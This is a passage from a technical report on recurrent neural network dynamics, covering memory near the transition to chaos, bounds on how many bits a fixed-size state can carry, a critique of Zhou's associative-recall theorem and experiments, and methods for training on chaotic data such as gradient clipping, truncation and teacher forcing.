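Some of these results depend on where noise enters. Schuecker and colleagues discuss an earlier discrete-time model with a single weak input, in which memory is constant for all g below 1 and falls in the chaotic regime. Memory peaks near the transition only if noise is also added when the output reads the state. This fits the signal-to-noise calculation, because amplifying a signal helps only against noise that arrives later. With this output noise, memory declines more slowly on the chaotic side of the transition than on the stable side, so a slightly chaotic network needs less precise tuning than a stable one.

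How much a network remembers also depends on the strength of its input. Around g² = 1.3, Haruna and Nakajima's network remembered more with an input variance of 0.02 than with 0.01 or 0.04. In *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks*, Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025) study saturating networks with a recurrent matrix of norm below 1. They add up the reconstruction scores over all lags, using an output that reads all N units. With weak enough input, the network behaves like a linear one and the total reaches its maximum, N. When the input is strong enough for each new value to saturate every unit, the state depends only on the latest input and the total drops to 1. They conclude that the total is useless for comparing architectures. A reported peak in memory capacity therefore applies only to the input used to measure it.

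Networks near the onset of chaos can also perform well for reasons other than memory. *Taming the chaos gently* (2025) trained random networks to produce target patterns and found the smallest errors when g was just above 1, which it attributes to the variety of activity in the untrained network. Training can then remove the chaos. *A model of temporal scaling correctly predicts that motor timing improves* starts with strongly connected networks whose activity could in principle encode elapsed time for much longer than a single unit's time constant. Under noise, chaos makes that activity unrepeatable, so training adjusts the recurrent weights until nearby runs return to the same complex path.

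### When a model needs expansion

A network needs expansion to have separate attractors and also to reproduce a chaotic system when running on its own. If its complete update had L of at most 1, two nearby runs could never move farther apart, but nearby runs of the real system do. To reproduce a largest Lyapunov exponent of λ, the network needs an L of at least e^λ, which is 2 for the doubling map.

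This requirement applies to the whole loop, including any output that the model reads back as input. The update s_t = 0.5 s_(t−1) + 0.5 x_t has L = 0.5 when x_t comes from outside data. If the model instead computes x_t = 2(2s_(t−1) mod 1) − s_(t−1) from its own state, the update becomes s_t = 2s_(t−1) mod 1. A forecaster can therefore contract while it reads measurements, which removes the effect of its arbitrary starting state, and expand once it starts predicting from its own output.

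Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, notes that neural networks already forecast systems that are chaotic in both space and time. However good the model is, it can forecast such systems only a limited time ahead. For example, if we know the doubling map's starting value to ten bits, we can predict only about ten steps before the uncertainty covers the whole interval. A faithful model has to lose its early state as fast as the real system does, and it is hard to train over long sequences because its gradients explode along the same trajectories.

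## How many bits about early inputs can a state of fixed size carry?

If a state has d components and each can take 2^b values, the whole state can take 2^(db) values. It can distinguish at most 2^(db) input histories, so it carries at most db bits about the inputs so far. This limit applies to every update, contractive or expansive. A Transformer avoids it only because it stores more entries as the text gets longer.

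The Lipschitz constant affects how many of these bits can concern the distant past. Zhou combines L with the size of the state and arrives at a bound of

d (b + T log₂ L)

bits after T steps.

### The proof and its three regimes

Suppose each component takes equally spaced values between 0 and 1, so neighbouring values are 2^(−b) apart. If two runs read the same inputs from starting states that differ by δ, their final states differ by at most L^T δ. A computer can represent the final difference only if it is at least about 2^(−b), so δ has to be at least

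2^(−b) / L^T = 2^(−(b + T log₂ L)).

Starting values closer together than this end up in the same stored state. Each component therefore preserves at most about b + T log₂ L bits of its starting value, and multiplying by d gives Zhou's bound.

When L is below 1, its logarithm is negative, and each step removes log₂(1/L) bits per component. MacKay and colleagues found the same cost for a single multiplication. For b = 16, the bound leaves these numbers of bits per component:

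| Steps T | L = 0.9 | L = 0.99 | L = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | 15.9 | 16.0 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 14.6 | 15.9 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.5 | 14.6 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

The bound reaches zero after b/log₂(1/L) steps, which is about 105, 1,100 and 11,100 steps for the three values of L. After that, the formula is negative, which means that all starting states have merged. Doubling b doubles these step counts, but adding components does not change them.

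The proof's bound is slightly too strict. The Lipschitz inequality limits Euclidean distance, and two states at opposite corners of the allowed range are √d apart. An update could rotate that whole difference into one component. For d = 64, this makes the difference in that component eight times as large, which adds three bits, so at L = 0.9 a trace of the starting state could last about 125 steps instead of 105. The proof also assumes that representable numbers are equally spaced, whereas floating-point numbers are closer together near zero.

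According to Zhou, the capacity falls with T when L < 1, stays at db when L = 1, and grows linearly with T when L > 1. For L = 1, db is only an upper bound, since the projection diag(1, 0) has L = 1 but discards the second coordinate. The growth for L > 1 cannot occur in a state of b-bit numbers, as explained below.

### The starting state is not the whole history

The two runs in the proof read the same inputs, so the bound concerns information about the starting state. Zhou nevertheless uses it to limit how many key-value pairs a model can recall, although the pairs arrive later, as inputs. A contractive update that we met earlier shows why this doesn't work:

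s_t = (s_(t−1) + x_t)/2, with each x_t equal to 0 or 1.

The binary digits of its state are the past inputs, newest first. Suppose the computer keeps four of them and drops the rest. Starting from zero, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 produce

0.1000, 0.0100, 0.1010, 0.1101, 0.0110.

The last state contains the four latest inputs, and the very first has just dropped off the end.

This update has L = 1/2, so Zhou's bound is b − T bits. With b = 16, the bound is zero after 16 steps and −984 bits after 1,000. But the state always holds the last 16 inputs exactly, which is the most 16 bits can hold.

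The argument becomes correct if we apply it only to the last a steps of a run. Whatever the model read before then can affect the final state only through s_(T−a), which serves as the starting state for those a steps. The final state therefore carries at most about

d (b + a log₂ L)

bits about all the inputs up to step T − a together. For the halving update this is b − a, which is exactly right, because b − a of the b inputs in the state are at least that old. The table above therefore also applies to early inputs if we read T as their age. With L = 0.99 and 16-bit components, almost nothing from more than 1,100 steps ago can remain, however large d is. The total amount of information need not fall, because newer inputs take the place of older ones.

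### Finite precision limits the total

With unlimited precision, the halving update would never drop a digit, so a single number would contain the whole input history even though the Lipschitz constant L is still 1/2.

To exclude models that pack unlimited information into one real number, Zhou assumes that L grows at most polynomially in d. But the halving update satisfies this assumption with L = 1/2 and still packs in unlimited information. The limit on total memory therefore comes from the finite b, and the Lipschitz condition alone does not impose one.

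Theorists have made heavy use of such states. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) describes a 1992 construction in which Siegelmann and Sontag simulate a Turing machine with a fixed number of neurons, by letting each neuron's value be arbitrarily precise. It adds that hardware would soon stop anyone from storing a long tape this way. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) gives the operations for a neuron whose value q encodes a stack of bits. To remove the top bit, the network computes

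4q − (2 · top + 1).

This corresponds to writing q in base four, with the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. For example, a stack with 1 on top of 0 is 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16, and removing the 1 leaves 13/4 − 3 = 1/4, which encodes the remaining 0. Adding a bit divides q by four, which contracts the state, and removing a bit expands it again. Because the digits 0 and 2 are unused, any stack with 0 on top has a value of at most 1/2 and any stack with 1 on top has a value of at least 3/4. This gap lets a unit with a finite slope tell them apart.

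The gaps repeat at every scale, so the possible states form a fractal. *Analyzing Echo-state Networks Using Fractal Dimension* (Mayer and Obst, 2022) starts from the observation that input sequences appear as fractal patterns in the states of recurrent networks. Tiňo and colleagues attribute such patterns to how contractive networks group histories by their latest symbols, with smaller groups nested inside larger ones.

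*What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?* (2026) proves that if a model has to distinguish a continuum of values, no decoder can recover every one of them exactly after an arbitrary disturbance of up to a fixed size r. Exact recovery would require the balls of radius r around the encoded values not to overlap. Each ball would then contain a different point with rational coordinates, which is impossible because there are only countably many such points and uncountably many values.

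Noise limits how much information a bounded state can carry, much as finite precision does, because only a finite number of states remain distinguishable under noise. If a component ranges from 0 to 1 and noise can move it by up to 0.001 in either direction, at most about 500 values can be reliably told apart. The component can therefore carry at most about 9 bits, even if the computer stores it in 32.

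### Why expansion adds no capacity

For d = 64, b = 16 and L = 1.1, Zhou's formula gives about 9,800 bits after 1,000 steps. The state cannot carry that many, because it has only 64 × 16 = 1,024 bits.

The formula counts starting differences that are too small to represent at first but later grow large enough. In a state of d numbers with b bits each, no two runs can start with such a difference. The final state is also limited to 2^b values per component. The correct upper bound for any L ≥ 1 is therefore db bits.

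If the state can grow, T log₂ L is the number of extra bits needed to store each component after T steps. An update that stretches the range of its state by a factor of L at every step, while keeping the spacing between values fixed, adds log₂ L bits per component each time. The memory of the earlier update s_t = 2s_(t−1) + x_t, for example, grows only because its storage does. In a bounded state, an expanding update has to discard digits, as the doubling map does.

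Zhou acknowledges that models cannot exploit the third regime in practice, and attributes this to gradient clipping and finite precision. Finite precision, which the theorem already assumes, is enough to rule the regime out. Gradient clipping changes only how training adjusts the weights, so it cannot change the number of values a state can take.

### The same result from entropy

Ribeiro and colleagues connected L with information in 2020 by a different route. They treat the state as a random vector with N components and measure its spread by its differential entropy H. A number spread evenly over an interval of length w has a differential entropy of log₂ w bits. For a smooth, one-to-one update, a change of variables gives

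H_(t+1) = H_t + the average of log₂ |det J|,

where the determinant of the Jacobian J is the factor by which the update changes volumes. Hadamard's inequality states that |det J| is at most the product of the lengths of the columns of J. No column is longer than ‖J‖, which is at most L, so |det J| is at most L^N and

H_(t+1) ≤ H_t + N log₂ L.

This is an upper bound on the new entropy. The paper prints it as a lower bound, although its proof leads to the version above. The update diag(0.9, 0.1) is a counterexample to the printed version. It has L = 0.9, so the printed version would allow the entropy to fall by at most 0.3 bits per step, but the update shrinks areas to 0.09 of their size and the entropy falls by 3.5 bits.

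The direction of the inequality matters most when L is above 1. The correct inequality then allows entropy to increase but doesn't guarantee it, contrary to Ribeiro and colleagues' conclusion that the entropy of such a system increases. For example, diag(2, 0.25) has L = 2 but halves every area, so each step lowers the entropy by one bit.

Differential entropy is not itself an amount of stored information. It can be negative, and it falls to minus infinity when the state converges to a single point, not to zero as the paper has it. Halving every number lowers it by one bit per component, even though one could undo the halving exactly if precision were unlimited. It becomes a count of bits once we round the state. With a spacing of 2^(−b), a smoothly spread state contains about H + Nb bits. If it starts evenly spread between 0 and 1 in every component, H is initially zero, and after T steps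 the count is at most about

N (b + T log₂ L).

This is Zhou's formula with N in place of d. It has the same restriction, because the calculation treats the inputs as fixed, whereas random inputs add entropy. In the halving update, for example, halving the state removes one bit at each step and reading an input adds one, so a state that starts evenly spread stays evenly spread.

### From bits to recalled pairs

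Zhou uses the size of the state to derive a limit on associative recall, a test in which a model reads n key-value pairs and must then give the value for one queried key. Each value is drawn independently and uniformly from V symbols, so it contains log₂ V bits. A state of q bits can support perfect recall of every pair only if n log₂ V ≤ q.

A model that makes occasional errors needs less information, and how much less can be calculated using information theory. The entropy of a variable is the average number of bits needed to specify it. The mutual information between two variables is the number of bits by which learning one reduces the entropy of the other. A state of q bits has at most q bits of mutual information with any variable, including the list of values.

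The second tool is the data processing inequality, under which a computation cannot add information about its source. The model computes its answer from the state and the queried key. The key alone contains no information about the value, so all the answer's information about the value comes from the state.

The third tool is Fano's inequality, which gives the least information that an answer with error rate ε can contain. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it by asking how much uncertainty about the true value remains once we have seen the answer. We can first ask whether the answer is right, which settles at most

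h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of uncertainty. If it is wrong, V − 1 values remain, so at most log₂(V − 1) bits are left, and this happens a fraction ε of the time. The answer must therefore supply at least

log₂ V − h(ε) − ε log₂(V − 1)

bits. Zhou uses a simpler and slightly smaller amount, (1 − ε) log₂ V − 1. Because the values are independent, the requirements for the n pairs add up, and

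n ≤ q / ((1 − ε) log₂ V − 1).

Zhou's main example has V = 32, an error rate of 10% and a state of 65,536 bits. Each pair requires at least 3.5 bits, so the state can hold at most 18,724 pairs. The full version of Fano's inequality raises the minimum to 4.04 bits per pair and lowers the limit to about 16,240 pairs.

This limit does not depend on the length of the text. If the number of pairs grows in proportion to the length, any state of fixed size will eventually be too small to store them all. Zhou describes an impossibility triangle, in which a model cannot combine fixed computation per step, a state of fixed size and recall that grows with the text. In a Transformer, both the computation per step and the state grow with the text. A model that rereads the whole text for each query can keep a small state, but its computation grows.

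The simplified formula works only if (1 − ε) log₂ V is greater than 1. With V = 32, accuracy must exceed 20%, while guessing gives 3%. Zhou is therefore wrong to state that the condition holds for any V of at least 4 when the model does better than guessing. When V = 2, the condition always fails, and Scarlett and Cevher advise using the full inequality, which requires 0.53 bits per pair at 90% accuracy.

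The impossibility result still holds after this correction, because the full expression is positive whenever accuracy is better than guessing. At V = 32 and 10% accuracy, each pair requires about 0.07 bits, so a state of 65,536 bits is limited to roughly 900,000 pairs.

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) avoids Fano's inequality by dividing the q bits among the n values, so the state can contain at most q/n bits about each value on average. If the same state had to store 100,000 values of 5 bits each, it would hold an average of at most 0.66 bits about each and lose at least 4.3. The bound limits only the average, so a model could also store about 13,100 values perfectly and none of the others.

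None of these arguments requires a Lipschitz constant. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for any recurrent model of fixed size without mentioning one. Zhou's Lipschitz version replaces q with d(b + T log₂ L). This replacement is valid only for pairs the model read at least T steps ago, by the argument about the last a steps.

### Zhou's experiments

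Zhou trained a new two-layer model of width 64 on this task with V = 32 for every combination of sequence length and number of pairs. The score is the largest number of pairs at which accuracy reached 90% on 200 test sequences. Gated linear attention is linear attention with a gate, computed from the input, that makes the state decay.

| Model | State at 64 tokens (bits) | Pairs recalled, 32 tokens | Pairs recalled, 64 tokens |
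|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 524,288 | 10 | 16 |
| Gated linear attention | 65,536 | 9 | 4 |
| Linear Transformer | 65,536 | 3 | 1 |
| Mamba | 65,536 | 1 | 1 |

Zhou also tested four-layer hybrids on 32 tokens. A model with only Mamba layers recalled one pair. Replacing one of the four layers with attention raised this to seven, and replacing two raised it to ten.

Zhou's experiment could not have contradicted the theorem, though Zhou takes it as confirmation because all the models with fixed-size states stayed far below the theoretical limit. Each pair takes up three tokens and the query takes two, so a 64-token sequence has room for at most 20 pairs, whose values contain 100 bits. The formula would rule out recalling 20 pairs only for a state of fewer than 70 bits, and the smallest state Zhou tested had 16,384.

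Longer sequences would not have helped with this vocabulary. Zhou draws the keys from the same 32 symbols without repeating any, so a sequence has at most 32 pairs. A table with one 5-bit entry per possible key takes 160 bits and solves the task at any length. A larger vocabulary allows more pairs but also lowers the limit, because each value contains more information. For a state of 65,536 bits, the number of available keys first reaches the limit at about 6,300, and a sequence with that many pairs has about 19,000 tokens.

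The test also limits the Transformer's scores. At most ten pairs fit into 32 tokens, and Zhou tried no more than 16 pairs with 64 tokens.

The experiments show that something other than the number of bits was limiting these models. Gated linear attention recalled three times as many pairs as the linear Transformer at 32 tokens, with a state of the same size. A Mamba model with 262,144 bits recalled only one pair. The scores of the two attention models with fixed-size states also fell as the sequences got longer, although the limit set by the number of bits does not depend on length. Part of that fall may come from the coarser test at 64 tokens, where Zhou tried only 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pairs, so a model that scored 4 could have a true capacity of anywhere from 4 to 7.

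Training is a likely cause of the low scores, since each model had only 8,000 training steps and a single random seed. The model's design may also matter, because Zhou's equations for Mamba contain no convolution. Koren and colleagues found that a simplified Mamba layer fails completely at recall without a convolution, but recalls almost perfectly with one over two neighbouring tokens, which lets it join each key to its value.

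### Testing recall with a smaller state

Shrinking a recurrent model's state can make it run out of memory on short sequences. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) compares several recurrent layers on tables of 8, 16 and 32 pairs. At a width of 128, every layer solved the task in every setting. The layers differed only at a width of 32, where one layer has a state of 1,024 numbers. Even there, the values in the largest table contain only about 150 bits.

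Koren and colleagues varied the size of the state until recall failed. They studied a simplified Mamba layer without decay, which updates its state as linear attention does, so the obstacle is cross-talk between pairs. Their formula for the probability of a correct answer is approximately

Φ(√(ND/(an + N)) − √(2 ln V)).

Here D is the width of the model, N is the number of state entries per channel, n is the number of pairs, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The constant a is 1 for a single query and about 5/4 for many. The first square root is the strength of the correct value's signal relative to the cross-talk. The second is roughly the largest of V random scores, which the signal has to exceed. For 16 pairs, a single query and V = 1,024, a model with N = D needs both to be about 36 to answer correctly 90% of the time.

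They trained models at many combinations of N and D and kept the best of several random seeds, to measure what a layer could store rather than how reliably training would find the solution. The measured accuracies closely followed the formula, which also held for vocabularies of up to 50,000 and contexts of up to 4,000 tokens. The complete Mamba layer followed the same curve, but the fitted value of the parameter *a* was about half as large, so the layer stored somewhat more. In pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, accuracy fell as the number of facts rose, and the model with the largest state retained the most.

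The precision b does not appear in the formula. When n is much larger than N, recall begins to fail at about n = ND/(2 ln V) pairs. Those pairs contain n log₂ V = ND/(2 ln 2) bits, or about 0.7 bits for each of the ND numbers. Storing each number in 32 bits instead of 16 would not raise this figure, because cross-talk already obscures the lower digits.

This explains much of the gap between the theoretical limit and what such layers achieve. For a state with N = D = 1,000, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a required accuracy of 90%, Zhou's limit with 16-bit numbers is about 1.2 million pairs, while the formula for the simplified Mamba layer gives about 27,000.

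## What does gradient clipping prevent, and what does it leave unchanged?

How much of its capacity a network uses depends on training. Training is harder when the update expands, because gradients can then grow as fast as the differences between states. The usual response is gradient clipping, in the form that Pascanu and colleagues proposed in 2012. If g is the gradient of the loss and c is a chosen threshold, the rule replaces g by

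(c/‖g‖) g

whenever ‖g‖ is at least c, and otherwise leaves it alone.

The 2012 rule adapts one from Mikolov's doctoral thesis that limits each entry of the gradient separately. With a threshold of c = 1, Mikolov's version turns (100, 1) into (1, 1), while the 2012 rule turns it into about (1, 0.01). The 2012 rule keeps the gradient's direction, so a small enough step still lowers the loss on the current batch. In practice the two versions behaved similarly. The choice of c mattered little, and the average gradient length over many updates is a good guide for setting it.

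### A wall in the training loss

Pascanu and colleagues justify gradient clipping by picturing the loss as a valley with one steep wall. A linear unit s_t = w s_(t−1) can produce such a wall. Suppose the unit starts at 0.5 and should reach 0.7 after 50 steps. Its final state is 0.5w^50, which has slope 25w^49 with respect to w and second derivative 1,225w^48. Between w = 0.9 and w = 1.1, the slope rises from 0.14 to about 2,700 and the second derivative from 8 to about 119,000. The loss is therefore nearly flat on one side of the valley and extremely steep on the other.

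At w = 1.1 the gradient of the squared error is about 309,000. With a step size of 0.001, an unclipped step moves w to about −308 and erases all earlier progress. If we clip the gradient to length 1, the step moves w only to 1.099. About 93 such steps bring w to within 0.001 of the solution, which is near 1.007.

Pascanu and colleagues give a necessary condition for exploding gradients, that L is above 1, and a sufficient one, that a small change carries the state across the boundary between two attractors. In the latch s_t = tanh(2s_(t−1)), starting states of 0.000001 and −0.000001 end up at 0.957 and −0.957, so the average slope of the final state between them is almost a million. The gradient still vanishes for a state that is already at an attractor.

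### The clipped gradient is as unbalanced as before

Suppose a gradient is the sum of 100 contributions, one for each past step, and the contribution from j steps back is 1.1^j. The latest step contributes 1, the earliest contributes about 12,500, and the total is about 137,800. The ten most recent steps contribute 15.9, or about 0.01% of the total, while the earliest ten contribute 61%.

Clipping the total gradient to length 1 divides every contribution by 137,800, so each step's share of the total stays the same. If the contributions are vectors that point in different directions, the clipped gradient still points almost exactly in the direction of the contributions from the earliest steps. Clipping prevents a huge parameter update, but it does not recover the signal from recent steps.

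Clipping does not help with vanishing gradients, because it never increases the gradient's norm. If the contribution from j steps back is 0.9^j, then in a 100-step sequence the most recent ten steps supply 65% of the total and the earliest ten about 0.005%. In 2012, Pascanu and colleagues trained networks to report the order of two symbols that appeared far apart in a long sequence. Clipping raised the success rate on short sequences, but beyond 20 steps training failed with or without it.

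"On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks" combines clipping with a penalty for any step at which the gradient changes length during backpropagation. With both, training succeeded every time on sequences of up to 200 steps. The penalty must be combined with clipping because it pushes the network away from its attractors and towards the boundaries between them, where gradients explode.

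Clipping alone lowered the training loss on the Nottingham collection of folk tunes from 3.67 to 3.21 and the test loss from 3.80 to 3.48. Because both losses fell, Pascanu and colleagues conclude that clipping makes optimisation easier and does not work by reducing overfitting.

### Clipping places no limit on L

Clipping limits how far one training step can move the weights, but many small steps can still add up to a change of any size. For example, 200 steps of length 0.001 can move a recurrent weight from 0.9 to 1.1. Clipping also has no effect after training. The update s_t = 1.1s_(t−1) + x_t amplifies differences in state by 10% per time step, regardless of how its weight was found.

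Unlike gradient clipping, a penalty on the size of the recurrent weights restricts the network's dynamics. Pascanu and colleagues note that it can keep the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent weight matrix below 1, but that the network then loses long-term memory.

Zhou gives no argument for the claim that clipping helps keep models from exploiting the expansive regime, but we can test it on an example from Miller and Hardt. They use the scalar update s_t = a s_(t−1) + x_t, starting at 0 with an input of 1 at every step. The desired output is also 1, so the correct value of a is 0. The loss is half the squared error at the last step T, and the i-th training step has size 1/i. They show that gradient descent diverges on long sequences if a starts outside the range from −1 to 1. The error grows roughly like a^(T−1) and its derivative like T a^(T−2), so the gradient grows like their product.

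With T = 10 and a starting value of 2, the gradient is about 4.2 million. The first training step takes a to about −4.2 million, and the second takes it beyond 10^113. If we clip the gradient to length 1, the same step sizes take a from 2 to 1, 0.5, 0.17, and on towards 0.

Now suppose the desired output at step 10 is about 15.9, which a = 1.1 would produce. The final state increases with a, so the gradient always has the right sign. The clipped steps overshoot the target and return, but after i steps the error in a is at most 1/i. Training therefore converges to an expansive update, with clipping active for most of the steps. Without clipping, the first step from a = 2 would again have changed a by millions.

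Clipping therefore does not prevent the expansive regime, and it can make that regime easier to learn. Zhou is still right that expansive models are often hard to train and that clipping may not overcome this difficulty. This example was easy because its loss has a single valley.

### How rough the loss can become

In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues proved upper bounds on two constants that describe how rough the loss can become as sequences get longer. The Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the parameters limits how large the gradient can be, and the Lipschitz constant of the gradient limits how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The theorem covers squared error and cross-entropy, averaged over N steps, and assumes that states and parameters stay within a bounded convex region. Its constant L covers changes in the parameters as well as in the state, so it is at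 least as large as the L used elsewhere in this report.

| | Bound on the loss's constant grows as | Bound on the gradient's constant grows as | Effect of doubling N from 100 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L > 1 | L^(2N) | L^(3N) | For L = 1.1, multiplies them by 1.9 × 10^8 and 2.6 × 10^12 |
| L = 1 | N | N³ | Multiplies them by 2 and 8 |
| L < 1 | A constant | A constant | None |

These are upper bounds, so a network with L above 1 may still have a smooth loss. In Miller and Hardt's example, the 2N arises because the error and its derivative each contribute a factor that grows like a^T.

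The gradient's Lipschitz constant matters because gradient descent is guaranteed to lower the loss only if each step is short compared with the distance over which the gradient changes. Clipping caps the step length, but the gradient may reverse direction over a much shorter distance. Pascanu and colleagues assumed a single wall in the loss surface beside a wide, smooth region, so that a short step can return to the smooth region. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that whole regions can be full of local minima. When they multiply all the weights of a two-dimensional LSTM by a factor s, the network behaves chaotically between about s = 0.9 and s = 1.45, and the loss has many closely spaced local minima in the same range.

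A function from Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, shows why clipping cannot help there:

l(x) = 0.1 sin(wx/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1.

The function is a wide bowl with a small ripple, and w sets how fast the ripple oscillates. At x = 5, the bowl has slope 0.1. For w = 100, the ripple's slope varies between about −3.2 and 3.2, so the gradient has the same sign as the bowl's slope at only about 51% of points near x = 5. Clipping shortens the gradient but keeps its sign, so the direction of the steps is still almost random. A method that compares the function's values over a wider range can still detect the bowl.

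### Training on chaotic data

A network that reproduces a chaotic system cannot avoid exploding gradients. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz, 2021) proves this for standard recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs and piecewise-linear networks. For almost every run that approaches a chaotic attractor, the gradient diverges as the sequence gets longer. If the network settles into a stable fixed point or cycle, the gradient stays bounded. In quasi-periodic runs, which combine rhythms that never line up exactly, the Jacobian products may grow or shrink, but not exponentially.

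No choice of architecture removes the problem, because an architecture that rules out positive Lyapunov exponents also rules out chaos. In 2021, Mikhaeil and colleagues tested clipping on simulated chaotic systems, temperatures from a weather station and recordings of brain activity. Networks trained with clipping matched the long-run behaviour of the data much worse than networks trained with the remedy described below, and using an LSTM did not eliminate the difference.

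Metz and colleagues found clipping just as ineffective for teaching a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to walk. They computed gradients through 400 steps of the simulator and tried many combinations of clipping threshold and learning rate, but none produced a useful gait. The loss looked smooth when averaged over the random choices of the controller, but the variance of the gradient between runs grew exponentially with the number of steps, so averaging over more runs soon required too much computation.

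### Cutting the chain of gradients

Truncation, the oldest alternative, stops the backward pass after a fixed number of steps. Unlike clipping, it changes the balance between contributions. Cutting the sum of 1.1^j after ten steps reduces it from 137,800 to 15.9, and the largest remaining contribution is only 2.4 times the smallest. But the gradient then contains no information about anything older than ten steps.

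In the ant task, only a narrow range of truncation lengths worked. The ant learned to lunge a short distance and stay on its feet when truncations were short, but learned nothing when they were long. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that doesn't differentiate through the simulator, easily outperformed every gradient-based attempt by Metz and colleagues.

*∇Mimic* (Lu and Chen, 2026) later reversed that ranking on a harder task. It used gradients through the simulator to train a simulated humanoid robot to imitate 40 recordings of human movement. The state update is one step of simulated physics and has no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, when the robot's feet almost touch, the derivative of the contact direction grows as the inverse of the distance between them.

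Most of the gradients were of ordinary size, but a single sample's gradient could be up to 6.5 × 10^24 times the median. One such sample in a batch of about 2,000 almost entirely determines the average. Clipping would shorten the average gradient to an acceptable length, but it would still contain practically nothing from the other samples.

Lu and Chen therefore clip each sample's gradient separately, relative to the median of the batch, at every step of the backward pass. Without this, training diverged or stalled. Their method passed PPO's six-hour score of 0.721 in 1.5 minutes and levelled off at 0.929. They also use the gradients to set targets for the robot's actions, so the improvement is not due to clipping alone. Because the limit is relative to the median, it removes rare extremes but would not correct growth that affects the whole batch equally.

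### Pulling the state back to the data

Data from a physical system offer another remedy, because they show where the state should have been at each step. In sparse teacher forcing, the method that Mikhaeil and colleagues compared with clipping, the trainer replaces the network's state every τ steps with one inferred from the data. The replacement does not depend on the earlier states, so it also cuts the chain of Jacobians. They recommend choosing

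τ = ln 2/λ,

where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent of the data. This is the time in which a small error doubles. The weather data had an exponent of about 0.017, which gives 41 steps.

Correcting the state at the start of each window matters as much as the cut between windows. With the same window length, but with each window restarted from zero or from the network's own last state, performance was as poor as with clipping. *Position* (2026), a paper on time-series modelling, still describes the formula for τ as a good rule for most simulated and real systems.

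Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, replaced these occasional resets with a gentle pull at every step. Before each update, they mix the network's state s with the state s̄ inferred from the data:

(1 − α)s + αs̄.

The data state does not depend on s, so each Jacobian is multiplied by 1 − α. If no Jacobian of the network has a norm above σ, where σ is at least 1, then choosing

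α = 1 − 1/σ

keeps every product of Jacobians at a norm of at most 1. In the example with contributions of 1.1^j, σ is 1.1 and α is about 0.09. Every contribution then becomes 1, and the most recent ten steps supply 10% of the gradient instead of 0.01%.

The pull applies only during training. The trained network runs with α = 0, so its update can be as expansive as fitting the data requires. Training can therefore keep gradients bounded without preventing the trained network from being expansive.

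Forcing strong enough for the worst step can be too strong for the others. If an update alternately stretches differences by 1.5 and 0.5, the formula gives an α of 1/3. The factors become 1 and 1/3, so the gradient vanishes. In practice, researchers adjust α during training or try several values. *Double projection for reconstructing dynamical systems* (2025), which uses the method as its state-of-the-art baseline for deterministic models, tested values from 0 to 0.5. Forcing also requires a target at every step, as Pascanu and colleagues pointed out, so it does not suit a task that provides only one answer at the end.

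### Longer sequences

The same pull can make training much faster. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* combines it with DEER, an algorithm that computes all the states of a sequence together. DEER guesses every state, compares each guess with what the update would produce, and corrects them all in parallel. A few rounds of correction are usually enough for a contractive model, but a chaotic one can need nearly as many rounds as the sequence has steps, which makes DEER slower than computing the states one at a time.

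When α is above 1 − 1/σ, the forced update is contractive, so DEER converges quickly even if the network is chaotic when it runs freely. The proof requires that the state have no more components than the data, but the method also worked in experiments with larger states. It was up to 870 times as fast as step-by-step training and made training on sequences of nearly 100,000 steps practical.

One test system had a slow cycle of 15,000 steps, and another was a model neuron that paused for more than 10,000 steps between bursts. Longer training sequences improved the match to the long-run behaviour of both, even with the same total amount of data per update. The networks could still learn such slow patterns with a contractive update because they had more state components than observed variables, and the pull acts only on the directions that the data determine. A further penalty encouraged part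 of the state to change slowly.

Models that are linear in the state during training avoid chaotic gradients without forcing, but they reproduced these systems poorly. The table shows the mismatch between the long-run behaviour of the model and that of the data, where lower is better.

| Model | Simulated predators and prey | Recordings from a rat or mouse neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear network with forcing | 0.6 | 0.68 |
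| Linear state-space model | 15 | 6.2 |
| Mamba-2 | 34.5 | 50.3 |

One cause is exposure bias. The linear models and Mamba-2 always received the true previous value during training, but afterwards had to continue from their own predictions. On the neuron recordings, Mamba-2's short-term forecasts were about as good as the nonlinear network's, but it settled at a fixed point when it ran on its own output. Training with a weak pull reduces this bias because the network has to continue largely from its own state during training.

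## How do rounding and limited range alter the three regimes?

In exact arithmetic, L limits how fast the difference between two states can grow. A computer rounds the state after every update, and the next update carries the error forward. This rounding can stop a contractive update from forgetting and an expansive update from recording anything new.

### How rounding errors accumulate

Suppose rounding moves the new state by at most u at each step, and let E_t be the distance between the rounded state and the exact one. The update multiplies the old distance by at most L, and rounding adds at most u:

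E_t ≤ L E_(t−1) + u.

Both runs start from the same state, so E_0 = 0, and unrolling gives

E_T ≤ u (1 + L + … + L^(T−1)).

The error is therefore at most u/(1 − L) for L below 1, Tu for L = 1, and u(L^T − 1)/(L − 1) for L above 1. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on a language model that combines Mamba-2 layers with attention, gives the same kind of sum for a linear layer, where all the later matrices multiply each past error.

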